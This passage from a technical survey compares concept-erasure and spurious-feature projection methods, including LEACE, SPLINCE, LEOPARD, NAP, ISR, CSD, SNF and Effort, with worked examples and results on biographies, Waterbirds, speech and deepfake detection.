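Up to scale, Σ_xx⁻¹g is the weight vector of the least-squares regression that predicts the concept. LEACE therefore moves each representation along g by an amount proportional to the regression's prediction. The orthogonal projection also moves it along g, but by an amount that depends only on g · x.

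In an example from Belrose and colleagues, X₁ and Z are independent and each equals 1 or -1 with equal probability, and X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with Z, so the orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero. LEACE instead replaces X₂ with X₁.

| Features (X₁, X₂) | Z | After the orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | -1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (-1, 0) | 1 | (-1, 0) | (-1, -1) |
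| (-1, -2) | -1 | (-1, 0) | (-1, -1) |

The orthogonal projection moves two of the points by a squared distance of 4 and leaves the other two in place, for an average of 2. LEACE moves every point by a squared distance of 1. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point in the subspace perpendicular to g, but erasing Z doesn't require moving the points into that subspace. The point (1, 1) still has a component along the second axis, but this component is now a copy of X₁, so it carries no information about Z and adds none about X₁.

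On the biographies described earlier, LEACE lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the edited features, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average representations of women and men over the whole dataset but not within each profession, and a refitted classifier can use the differences that remain.

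Orthogonal projections have the practical advantage of never lengthening a vector. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of several language models, the features at some layers grew until the computation failed. This never happened with spectral attribute removal (SAL), the orthogonal projection that deletes the same subspace. To prevent the growth, they used a weighted average of the two matrices, with the weight chosen so that the total variance does not rise. The average still erases the concept exactly, because PΣ_xz = 0 holds for both matrices and so for any weighted average of them.

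### Preserving the covariance with the task

LEACE ignores the task label y. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition, PΣ_xy = Σ_xy, so that the edited features keep their original covariance with y. Their method, SPLINCE (first called SPLICE), makes the smallest edit that meets both conditions:

P = W⁻¹V(U^T V)⁻¹U^T W

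The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the directions perpendicular to WΣ_xz. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for a space that contains WΣ_xy and every direction perpendicular to both WΣ_xz and WΣ_xy. The solution requires that the whitened concept and task subspaces have no direction in common. If these subspaces are perpendicular, SPLINCE and LEACE are the same.

The toy data show what the second condition involves. With a correlation of 0.9, Σ_xz points along (1, 0.9) and Σ_xy along (0.9, 1), only 6° apart. Applying the three formulas to the pair (s, m) gives:

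| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| SAL (orthogonal) | (-0.50, 0.55) × (m - 0.9s) |
| LEACE | (0, 1) × (m - 0.9s) |
| SPLINCE | (4.7, 5.3) × (m - 0.9s) |

All three keep the same quantity, m - 0.9s. SPLINCE restores the covariance with the task by scaling up that quantity, which also scales up its unwanted dependence on s.

An experiment on the pixels of CelebA photographs seems to show this magnification. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters removed smiling and preserved glasses in a sample where the two labels agreed 90% of the time. On average, SPLINCE darkened the glasses of people who were not smiling and lightened the area around the eyes of smiling people without glasses. A combination like m - 0.9s is largest in magnitude in these two rare groups. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters interpret the changes as SPLINCE accentuating the features useful for recognising glasses, which is fair, but the accentuation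 depends on whether the person is smiling.

### Projections with the same kernel

The table is an instance of a general result that Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove, and it settles much of the choice between orthogonal and oblique projections. Let A and B be any two projections with the same kernel. For any x, the vector x - Bx lies in the kernel of B, because Bx - B²x = 0. It therefore lies in the kernel of A too, so A(x - Bx) = 0, which means:

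Ax = ABx

A linear head with weights θ on the features edited by A has the score θ^T Ax = θ^T ABx = (A^T θ)^T Bx, which is the score of a head with weights A^T θ on the features edited by B. The same argument works with A and B exchanged, so linear heads can produce the same scores from either set of features. If training minimises a loss that depends only on the scores and has a unique minimum, heads trained on the two sets will make the same prediction for every input.

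The result covers a new linear head trained without a penalty on its weights. It does not cover these cases:

- **A frozen head.** The weights cannot adapt to the place where the projection sends the features.
- **A head trained with a weight penalty.** Equal scores can require weights of different sizes, so the penalty favours some projections over others.
- **An edit in a middle layer.** The later layers are usually frozen, and they are not linear.

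Perfectly separable training data are another exception, because the maximum-margin classifier that logistic regression then approaches depends on distances, which differ between projections.

Experiments agree with the theorem. As Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters weakened the penalty in tests on the biographies, the differences between SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL became indistinguishable from zero. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compared several erasure methods on features from pretrained networks. LEACE and SPLINCE had identical worst-group accuracy on three of four datasets and differed by half a point on the fourth.

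Changing the kernel affected accuracy far more than choosing between LEACE and SPLINCE. On Waterbirds, Pont and Garth measured a worst-group accuracy of 56.5% with unedited features and 13.7% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. When they trained a transformation to reduce the overlap between bird and background information before erasing the background, LEACE reached 74.5% and SPLINCE 74.2%. The transformation uses the task label, as JSE does, and changes which information the erasure step deletes.

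### SPLINCE on the biographies

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tested SPLINCE on a task where gender and profession were strongly linked. They fine-tuned BERT on 75,000 biographies to recognise professors, and varied how often "professor" coincided with "male". They then removed gender, trained a new head with a weight penalty, and tested on data without the link. When the labels agreed 90% of the time, LEACE reduced the squared length of the covariance with the task label to 7% of its original value and SAL reduced it to 0.1%, while SPLINCE preserved all of it by design.

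As the link grew stronger, SPLINCE pulled ahead of the other two methods in both average and worst-group accuracy. Its projection cannot have preserved more information, because all three projections have the same kernel. More likely, its magnified features let the head reach the same scores with smaller weights, which reduces the penalty's effect on the task direction. If so, a different penalty might achieve much the same result.

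They also ran the methods on the complete dataset of 28 professions. The gap in the table is the percentage-point difference between the sexes in the rate of correct identification.

| Edit | Accuracy, frozen head | Gap, frozen head | Accuracy, new head | Gap, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| SAL (orthogonal) | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
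| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

With a frozen head, the orthogonal projection lowered accuracy by about 3 points and the oblique ones by about 0.2. Retraining the head removed this difference, even though the new heads had a weight penalty. SPLINCE had no real advantage over LEACE in either setting, perhaps because gender is less closely tied to the 28 professions than to the constructed professor label. No method narrowed the gap by much more than 2 points.

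When Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters edited one of BERT's later layers without retraining the rest, SPLINCE's advantage appeared mainly near the end of the network, where the features covary most with gender and profession. They acknowledge that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, because it preserves the task covariance even when that requires a larger edit. This limits its use in language models, where retraining is often impractical.

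An orthogonal projection is usually good enough if the head will be retrained, and the effort is better spent on choosing the kernel. If the head is frozen, LEACE is a sensible default.

### What remains for a non-linear classifier

A non-linear classifier can still detect a concept when the average features are the same for every class. Suppose a feature is always 0 for land backgrounds, and is -1 or 1 equally often for water backgrounds. Its average is 0 for both, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but its square identifies the background perfectly.

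LEOPARD, the method introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tries to make the groups' whole distributions match. It learns a d × r matrix U with nearly orthonormal columns and uses UU^T as the projection, so r is the number of dimensions it keeps. For two groups, the training loss includes an estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(x, x′) within group 1 + average k(x, x′) within group 2 - 2 × average k(x, x′) across the groups

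x and x′ are two projected representations, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. With a Gaussian k, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A second term in the loss penalises departures from U^T U = I, and a final step replaces UU^T with the nearest exact orthogonal projection. Matching on MMD tends to leave some strong linear signals, so a "cascaded" version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE and then runs LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions.

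Orthogonality rules out the trivial solution in which the optimiser makes the groups match by sending every representation to the same point. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* also defends orthogonal projections on the ground that they preserve distances between representations. But they preserve a distance exactly only when the two representations differ solely within the retained subspace, and LEOPARD often removes most of the space.

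The next table gives results for frozen BERT features of the biographies, with non-linear classifiers predicting gender and profession. Always guessing the most common answer would score 53.5% on gender and 33.5% on profession. FaRM and KRaM are erasure methods that train non-linear networks to edit the features.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (768 dimensions) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
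| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |

With 150 dimensions, LEOPARD hid gender better than either alternative and kept more of the information about professions. Profession accuracy still fell by 14.5 points, compared with 2 points when LEACE hid gender from linear classifiers alone. On a set of tweets labelled by dialect and sentiment, LEOPARD did worse than FaRM and KRaM. Keeping 15 dimensions, it reduced dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. A linear projection has to discard many dimensions to hide a concept that the network encodes non-linearly.

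Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every non-linear classifier from recovering a concept without destroying useful information, unless the data-generating process is known in detail. In the worst case, the features could contain the concept in encrypted form. As with other linear edits, the information that remains about the concept matters mainly in layers before the last.

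Matching whole distributions also does not separate correlated factors. In Waterbirds, matching the features of water and land photographs also removes information about the bird. Pont and Garth measured the same low worst-group accuracy for LEOPARD and LEACE on this dataset.

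## Finding the subspace from differences between environments

A dataset from several sites, cameras or speakers contains evidence about spurious factors even if nobody has labelled them. If the causal factor stays the same while the environment changes, any difference between the representations reflects something a classifier probably doesn't need. Methods based on this idea differ mainly in how closely they match the examples they compare, which can be recordings of one person, photographs with the same label, or two versions of one image. CARE, a method for language models, also uses environments to find concept directions, but SeLop does not use environments.

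### Nuisance attribute projection

Speaker verification systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person. The channel (the telephone line, handset or microphone) also affects a recording, so a system can mistake a change of channel for a change of speaker. In the mid-2000s, Solomonoff, Campbell and colleagues addressed this with nuisance attribute projection (NAP).

The systems of the time fitted a statistical model to the sound of each recording and listed the model's parameters in one long vector. Let x_sh be the vector for recording h of speaker s, and let x̄_s be the average of that speaker's vectors. NAP computes the within-speaker covariance matrix, which up to a constant is:

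S = Σ_s Σ_h (x_sh - x̄_s)(x_sh - x̄_s)^T

The columns of Q are the r eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues, and the system replaces every vector x with (I - QQ^T)x. Among all orthogonal projections that remove r directions, this one leaves the smallest total squared distance between recordings and their speakers' averages. Typically r was a few dozen, while the vectors had tens of thousands of entries.

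If each vector is the sum of a speaker part and a channel part, subtracting x̄_s cancels the speaker part, and S describes only the channels. INLP wouldn't cancel the speaker part, so its classifier could learn to recognise channels by the pitch of the voice if most of the women had used one type of handset. S also includes changes in a speaker's mood or health, but these don't help to identify anyone either.

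*Linear and non linear kernel GMM supervector machines for speaker verification* (Dehak, Dehak et al., 2007) reports an equal error rate of 6.3% with NAP on the main test of a 2006 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. This means that, at a single threshold, the system accepts 6.3% of impostors and rejects 6.3% of genuine speakers. The system also used model normalisation and a non-linear kernel, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the projection. *A comparison of session variability compensation techniques for SVM-based speaker recognition* (McLaren, Vogt et al., 2007) provides more direct support. It found that NAP reduced the effects of differences between sessions on two NIST datasets, as did a rival method that accounts for those differences while fitting the speaker model.

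Within-class covariance normalisation (WCCN) also uses S, but it shrinks each direction according to its variance instead of deleting directions. In *NAP and WCCN*, Kajarekar and Stolcke (2007) found that WCCN was more sensitive to the choice of background speakers, the people whose recordings serve as examples of other voices. In *Simple and Efficient Speaker Comparison using Approximate KL Divergence*, Campbell and Karam (2010) kept the projection but weighted it, and training it still took only a simple eigenvector calculation.

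### Invariant-feature subspace recovery

Photographs of the same bird in two places are rare, so image classifiers usually have to make do with looser comparisons. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, compare examples that have the same label but come from different environments. Their method, ISR, assumes that the features have the form:

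x = A z_c + B z_e

Here z_c contains d_c invariant features and z_e contains d_s spurious ones, and the square matrix [A, B] is invertible. For a label y of 1 or -1, z_c has mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment. The mean yμ_e and variance σ_e² of z_e depend on the environment e.

The first version, ISR-Mean, uses only averages. Among examples with y = 1, the average of x in environment e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e. Subtracting the averages for two environments gives B(μ_1 - μ_2), because the invariant part cancels. ISR-Mean runs principal component analysis on the averages from all environments. The components with non-zero variance span the spurious directions, which are the columns of B. The method keeps the d_c components with zero variance and trains a new head on them.

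This is the projection I - QQ^T, where the columns of Q span the column space of B. The columns of A don't have to be perpendicular to those of B, because the new head can compensate for the distortion.

The averages from E environments differ from one another in at most E - 1 independent directions, so ISR-Mean needs at least d_s + 1 environments. It also requires that no environment's spurious mean be a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), because such an environment would add no new direction.

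ISR-Cov, the second version, uses covariances. The covariance of x among examples with y = 1 is σ_c² AA^T + σ_e² BB^T, and the difference between two environments is:

(σ_1² - σ_2²) BB^T

The eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span all the spurious directions, so two environments are enough. This relies on the strong assumption that the variance changes between environments along every spurious direction. If the amount of water in the background varies more at one site than at another, but the lighting varies equally at both, the method finds the direction for water and misses the one for lighting.

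*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023), a later extension to several classes, needs fewer environments when using averages. With k classes, each extra environment can supply k differences, so d_s/k + 1 environments are enough, rounding up. For 10 spurious dimensions and 5 classes, that is 3 environments instead of 11. But the differences must point in different directions for different classes. In the two-class model above they don't, because the averages for the two classes are mirror images.

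### An example with too few environments

Suppose a representation has one feature for the bird, one for water and one for haze. The table gives the average value of each feature for waterbirds at three sites. The averages for landbirds have the opposite signs. Each feature has independent noise with variance 1, and the training data come from sites 1 and 2 only.

| Site | Bird | Water | Haze | Water minus haze |
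|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (unseen) | 1 | 0 | 2 | -2 |

The averages at sites 1 and 2 differ by (0, 1, 1), so ISR-Mean removes the sum of water and haze. Water minus haze is also spurious, but its average is the same at both training sites, so it can't be distinguished from a feature of the bird using the training data.

A new head will use this remaining feature because it raises accuracy at the training sites from 84% with the bird alone to 89%. At site 3, where the feature's correlation with the label is reversed, the head's accuracy is only 50%. Adding site 3 to the training data would supply the difference (0, -2, 1). ISR-Mean would then remove both spurious directions, and accuracy would be 84% at every site. ISR-Cov could not help here because the variances are the same at every site.

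### How well ISR works

On synthetic data with five spurious dimensions, both versions behaved as the theory predicts. ISR-Mean matched a classifier that uses only the invariant features once it had more than five environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two environments if the spurious variances differed between them.

In their tests on real data, Wang and colleagues treated each value of the spurious factor as an environment. In Waterbirds, one environment contains all the photographs with water backgrounds and the other contains all those with land backgrounds. The environment label is therefore also a background label, so these tests don't show that ISR works without background labels. With two environments, ISR-Mean can find only one direction, the within-class difference in averages that Deng and colleagues penalise during training.

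The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks trained in three ways, with their original heads and after ISR.

| Dataset and training | Original head | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA, reweighted | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
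| CelebA, group DRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI, reweighted | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

The gains are large after ordinary training and mostly small after group DRO, which already uses the same labels. ISR-Cov lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 90.1% after ordinary training, although Wang and colleagues say that average accuracy stays about the same.

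ISR also trains a new head, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the projection. An experiment with frozen CLIP features of Waterbirds isolates it by comparing ISR with a new head trained on the unprojected features. That head had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%, which ISR-Mean raised to 71.8% and ISR-Cov to 55.8%. Reweighting the training examples without projection reached 82.5%, and adding ISR-Mean raised this to 85.1%. The projection therefore helps by itself, but reweighting helps more and needs the same labels. ISR-Cov did better than ISR-Mean on Waterbirds in the earlier test but worse here, so it is hard to know in advance which to choose.

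The case for using ISR is stronger when only some images have environment labels, because it can estimate the subspace from those images alone. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% with labels for a random 10% of the Waterbirds training set, and ISR-Cov reached 80.9% with labels for half of it.

### Splitting the classifier's weights

Another way to compare environments is to look at their classifiers instead of their features. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, assume that the label has the same relationship to some features everywhere, while its relationship to others varies. A linear classifier trained for environment i then has weights of the form:

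w_i = w_c + W_s γ_i

The common part w_c is the same in all environments. The k columns of W_s are the specific directions, and γ_i contains their weights in environment i. After training, the method (CSD) discards W_s and every γ_i and classifies with w_c alone.

Suppose the best weights on a causal and a spurious feature are (1, 2) in one environment and (1, -1) in another. Their average, (1, 0.5), still uses the spurious feature. The difference between the two weight vectors, (0, 3), lies along the spurious direction, and removing that direction from either classifier leaves (1, 0).

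The split is not unique without a further condition, because part of w_c could move into W_s γ_i. Piratla and colleagues prove that requiring w_c to be perpendicular to W_s recovers their target, the true common classifier minus its component in the specific subspace. As with a frozen head at the last layer, projecting the weights has the same effect as projecting the features. The proof also requires more than k environments, as ISR-Mean does.

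Unlike the feature-based methods, CSD removes a direction only if its relationship to the label changes between environments. If one microphone is noisier than another, every feature may carry some information about the microphone, including the useful ones. A method that removed all information about the environment would then leave no features to use.

CSD trains the whole network and the split weights together. The loss is the sum of the error with each environment's own weights w_i, the error with w_c, and a penalty for departures from orthogonality. On a task with handwritten Devanagari characters from 76 writers, CSD was 87.3% accurate on new writers, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training and 85.8% for CSD without the penalty. The gain is modest, but the comparison suggests that orthogonality contributes to it.

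CSD reduces to ordinary training when it uses no specific directions, and its estimate of w_c becomes noisy when it uses too many. The table shows accuracy at recognising spoken words from new speakers.

| Specific directions | 50 training speakers | 200 training speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| 24 | 72.3% | 87.4% |

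Piratla and colleagues also checked what a specific direction had learned, using digits rotated by five angles from 15° to 75° and treating each angle as an environment. When they classified with the specific part alone, the probabilities of the correct digit separated the angles and put them in order, whereas the angles largely overlapped when they used the common part alone. Accuracy on digits at 0° and 90°, which were not in the training data, rose from 93.6% to 94.7%.

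### When the subspace cannot be recovered

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study the limits of any method that uses environments. In their problem, a d-dimensional space divides into an invariant subspace of dimension k and a perpendicular spurious subspace of dimension d - k, and the goal is to recover the invariant subspace. All variables are normally distributed. The label depends on the invariant features in the same way in every environment, but the distribution of the spurious features, given the invariant ones, varies.

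They measure the diversity of the environments with a separation parameter γ. For spurious coordinate j, let Δ_j(x) be the largest difference between any two environments in the coordinate's average value, given invariant features x. Then:

γ² = average over x of max_j Δ_j(x)²

Most of the results concern a simpler case, in which Y is a numerical label and the spurious features in environment e equal μ_e Y plus noise. If μ_e is the same in every environment, so is the distribution, and no amount of data can identify the invariant subspace.

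A large γ does not guarantee recovery either, because it reflects only the coordinate that changes most. The condition that Zhou and colleagues prove sufficient, apart from rare coincidences in which effects cancel exactly, uses the matrix:

F = Σ_{e<e′} (μ_e - μ_e′)(μ_e - μ_e′)^T

F must have full rank, d - k, so that the differences between environments cover every spurious direction. In the example above, sites 1 and 2 have μ_1 = (2, 1) and μ_2 = (1, 0). With these values γ is 1, but F is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction water minus haze.

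The rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, so full rank requires d - k + 1 environments. A 512-dimensional representation with 10 invariant dimensions would need 503. Recovery from a few environments therefore depends on the spurious variation having low rank or other useful structure, such as the changes in variance that ISR-Cov uses.

Even when the subspace is identifiable, the environments may be too similar for the amount of data. If every spurious direction shifts by an amount comparable to γ, the critical number of samples per environment is proportional to:

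k(d - k) / (number of environments × γ²)

Every estimator has a large error on some problem of this kind with fewer than half the critical number, but with more than twice that number there is an estimator whose error shrinks as the data grow. Halving γ quadruples the data required, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, under a hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can find the invariant direction in some problems where an exhaustive search can find it from a moderate amount of data. They assume it is hard to find a sparse direction v in features Z such that Y depends on Z only through v · Z. They then add one spurious feature, W = μ_e Y + noise, to each example, and show that any fast algorithm that found the invariant direction would also solve the original problem. They present the assumption as plausible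 and don't derive it from better-known conjectures.

This result is only limited evidence against projection methods. In the construction, W is easy to find because its covariance with Y changes between environments, and projecting it out removes the spurious correlation completely. The hard part is finding v among the other features, which have the same distribution in every environment, and this would be just as hard without W.

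In experiments on synthetic data with 4 invariant features out of 20, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of features identified correctly from 20%, the level expected from random guessing, to 100%.

The evidence from real images is weaker. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, rose from 74% in a "low diversity" setting to 86% in a "high diversity" one. But the high-diversity setting also removed the shared link between background and bird. Ordinary training, which doesn't use environments, improved more, from 68% to 84%. The easier training data probably explain much of IRM's gain.

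Zhou and colleagues recommend checking diversity before choosing a method. Their check measures how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, then takes the median over features. A low value is a useful warning, but a high value is less reassuring because the check measures each coordinate separately. In the example with two sites, water and haze would each appear to vary, and the check would miss the combination of them that doesn't vary.

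### Training a network to keep nuisance variation separate

If the network has mixed nuisance variation with the features that distinguish the classes, even accurately estimated directions can be harmful to remove. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, change the representation during training to prevent this. For each class c, let φ_c be the average representation of its examples, multiplied by the class's share of the data. Let S_w be the within-class covariance matrix, the counterpart of NAP's within-speaker matrix. Their penalty, called signal-noise factorization (SNF), can be written as:

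Σ_c φ_c^T S_w φ_c

The penalty is large when examples of the same class vary along the directions of the class averages. It does not apply to variation in other directions, so the network can lower the penalty by moving nuisance variation into those directions without suppressing it.

Kirti and Zylberberg trained ResNet-18 networks on BloodMNIST, a set of 17,092 microscope images of eight types of blood cell. They then corrupted the test images in 11 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The clean and corrupted versions of an image show the same cell, so subtracting the clean version's representation from the corrupted version's gives the exact effect of the corruption. The baseline in the table uses only the standard penalty on large weights, and the SNF network adds the new penalty.

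| Measure | Baseline | SNF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 57.9% | 61.0% |
| Share of corruption variance in the class subspace | 61.0% | 16.3% |
| Directions needed for 90% of corruption variance | 11 | 33 |

The class subspace is the span of the eight vectors φ_c, so it has at most 8 of the 512 dimensions. If the effects of corruption were spread evenly across all dimensions, the class subspace would contain about 1.6% of their variance. The SNF penalty moved most of the corruption out of the class subspace, but the share that remained was still about ten times that.

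They then estimated the main corruption directions from validation images, projected them out of the test representations and kept the head frozen. For the SNF network, removing 10 directions raised accuracy on corrupted images from 60.9% to 69.3%, and removing more gradually reduced the gain. The same procedure lowered accuracy for both the baseline and a network trained with a different penalty, which makes the class averages orthogonal to one another, and removing more directions lowered it further. Projection therefore helped when the network separated the classes from the nuisance variation, but not when it only made the classes orthogonal to one another.

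These results come from three training runs per method, and the validation images had the same 11 kinds of corruption as the test images. The directions were largely specific to each kind, so removing those estimated from blur, for example, would probably do little for an unfamiliar corruption. Kirti and Zylberberg did not compare the projection with retraining the head on the corrupted validation images, which might have worked as well or better. The projection has a practical advantage over retraining because it needs only pairs of clean and corrupted images, without cell labels.

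## Using variance to tell spurious directions from causal ones

Measuring how much representations vary along a direction requires no labels for the spurious factor and no division of the data into environments. Several recent methods use this variance to decide whether to remove or protect a direction. Some treat the directions with the most variance as spurious, while others treat them as useful.

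### Principal components and singular values

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to those already found. The unit vectors in these directions are the principal components, and they are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its component, so a component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

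Singular value decomposition (SVD) applies to any matrix A and writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

A = UΣV^T = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...

The u_i are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v_i, and the singular values σ_i are ordered from largest to smallest. If the rows of A are representations with their average subtracted, the v_i are the principal components and σ_i² is proportional to the variance along v_i. If A is a layer's weight matrix, σ_i is the factor by which the layer scales an input along v_i. Inputs may rarely point along v_i, so a large singular value in a weight matrix does not imply a large variance in the features.

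### Large directions as spurious

The version of CLIP's image encoder that SeLop uses divides a picture into patches and represents each patch by 1,024 numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled 100,000 of these patch vectors from each of five deepfake datasets and ran PCA on them. The first 32 components generally held over 75% of the variance, so on average each held about 90 times as much as each of the other 992.

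They conclude that the leading components encode identity, background and other content, while the traces of forgery lie in the long tail of small components. They call this "low-rank spurious bias". This is why they remove a low-rank subspace, although SeLop learns that subspace from the classification loss, not from the PCA.

The variance is clearly concentrated, but the evidence about what the components encode is indirect. It comes from GradCAM heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output. The maps show CLIP responding to the person and the background, but they do not isolate any single component. Also, two patches from one photograph show the same person, so part of the variance probably reflects the difference between an eye and a wall, which has little to do with identity.

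### Large directions as causal

Li, Xu and colleagues make the opposite assumption in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025). Using their method, Cauvis, they train an object detector on clear-day driving scenes and test it in fog, in rain and at night. Cauvis keeps a pretrained network frozen and adds learnable vectors, called prompts, which interact with the image features through attention. Attention computes a matrix of weights that set how much each position draws on each of the others.

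Li and colleagues apply SVD to this matrix. They assume that causal features occupy a low-dimensional subspace and therefore produce the largest singular values, while spurious correlations produce small ones. They expect training to shrink the small values and do not apply a fixed cutoff.

They also argue that the attention layer performs a back-door adjustment, the standard formula for the effect of setting X when a confounder Z influences both X and Y:

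P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Li and colleagues treat each prompt as a value of Z and say the attention weights approximate P(z | X). But averaging P(Y | X, z) with the weights P(z | X) gives P(Y | X), the ordinary association that the adjustment should correct. Weighting by P(z), as the adjustment requires, gives the same average if Z is independent of X, a case they mention, but then Z is not a confounder.

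The detector's mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, was 60.7% over the five weather conditions, compared with 54.3% without the prompts. The best of six other ways of adapting the same pretrained network scored 59.7%. These comparisons don't measure what the large or small singular directions encode.

Their experiment on spurious correlation does not measure this either. They raised the association between white and trucks in the training data from 75% to 90%. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on similarly biased test data and fell by 21% on unbiased data. This is good evidence that detectors exploit colour. However, white covers most of the visible surface of these trucks, so it isn't obvious why such a prominent feature would appear only in the small singular directions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this one colour bias is a preliminary test and cannot represent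 the variety of spurious correlations in real data.

### Effort: large directions as knowledge to preserve

In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce Effort, a method that applies SVD to a network's weights. When they trained an ordinary network to detect manipulated faces, it learned the particular fakes in its training set within a few iterations, while its loss on real faces was still about 100 times its loss on fakes. Two principal components captured nearly all the variance in its features. They blame this narrowness for the network's failures on new kinds of fake, and Effort is meant to avoid it by preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining.

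Effort modifies the weight matrices in CLIP's attention layers. For each n × n matrix W, it works as follows:

1. Compute the decomposition W = UΣV^T.
2. Freeze W_r, the sum of the r pieces with the largest singular values.
3. Train the remainder, ΔW, by adjusting the vectors u_i and v_i and the singular values σ_i of the last n - r pieces. The layer then uses W_r + ΔW.

Training only the component of each matrix with the smallest singular value gave the best results. This requires 0.19 million trainable parameters in a network of 307 million.

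Two penalties limit the changes. With hats marking the values during training, they are:

- orthogonality: ‖Û^T Û - I‖² + ‖V̂^T V̂ - I‖²
- singular values: | ‖Ŵ‖² - ‖W‖² |

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which for W equals the sum of its squared singular values. The orthogonality penalty keeps the trained vectors perpendicular to the frozen ones and to each other, and the singular-value penalty keeps the overall size of the weights constant. Effort averages each penalty over all the modified matrices and adds both to the classification loss with adjustable coefficients.

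When only one piece is trained, satisfying the penalties exactly would prevent learning. In n dimensions, only one direction is perpendicular to n - 1 others, so u and v would have to keep their original directions, apart from a possible change of sign. The singular-value penalty would then fix σ. Effort can therefore learn only by violating both constraints somewhat, and the penalties mainly limit how far the weights move.

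### What Effort's ablations show

Yan and colleagues trained several versions on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and manipulated videos. They tested them on Celeb-DF-v2, a separate deepfake dataset, and on fakes made with SimSwap, a face-swapping method that wasn't used in the training data. The table gives the AUCs.

| Version | Celeb-DF-v2 | SimSwap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Effort | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.859 |
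| Decomposition only | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.925 |
| With the orthogonality penalty | 0.945 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| With the singular-value penalty | 0.944 | 0.927 | 0.936 |
| With both penalties | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.941 |

The decomposition accounts for most of the improvement. But the version without Effort retrains all of CLIP, so the gain could come from training far fewer parameters and not from the choice of singular directions. Effort also helped two other pretrained networks, though less. The average rose from 0.838 to 0.872 for BEiT-v2 and from 0.795 to 0.837 for SigLIP. (The paper prints 0.867 for SigLIP, which does not match the average of its two scores.)

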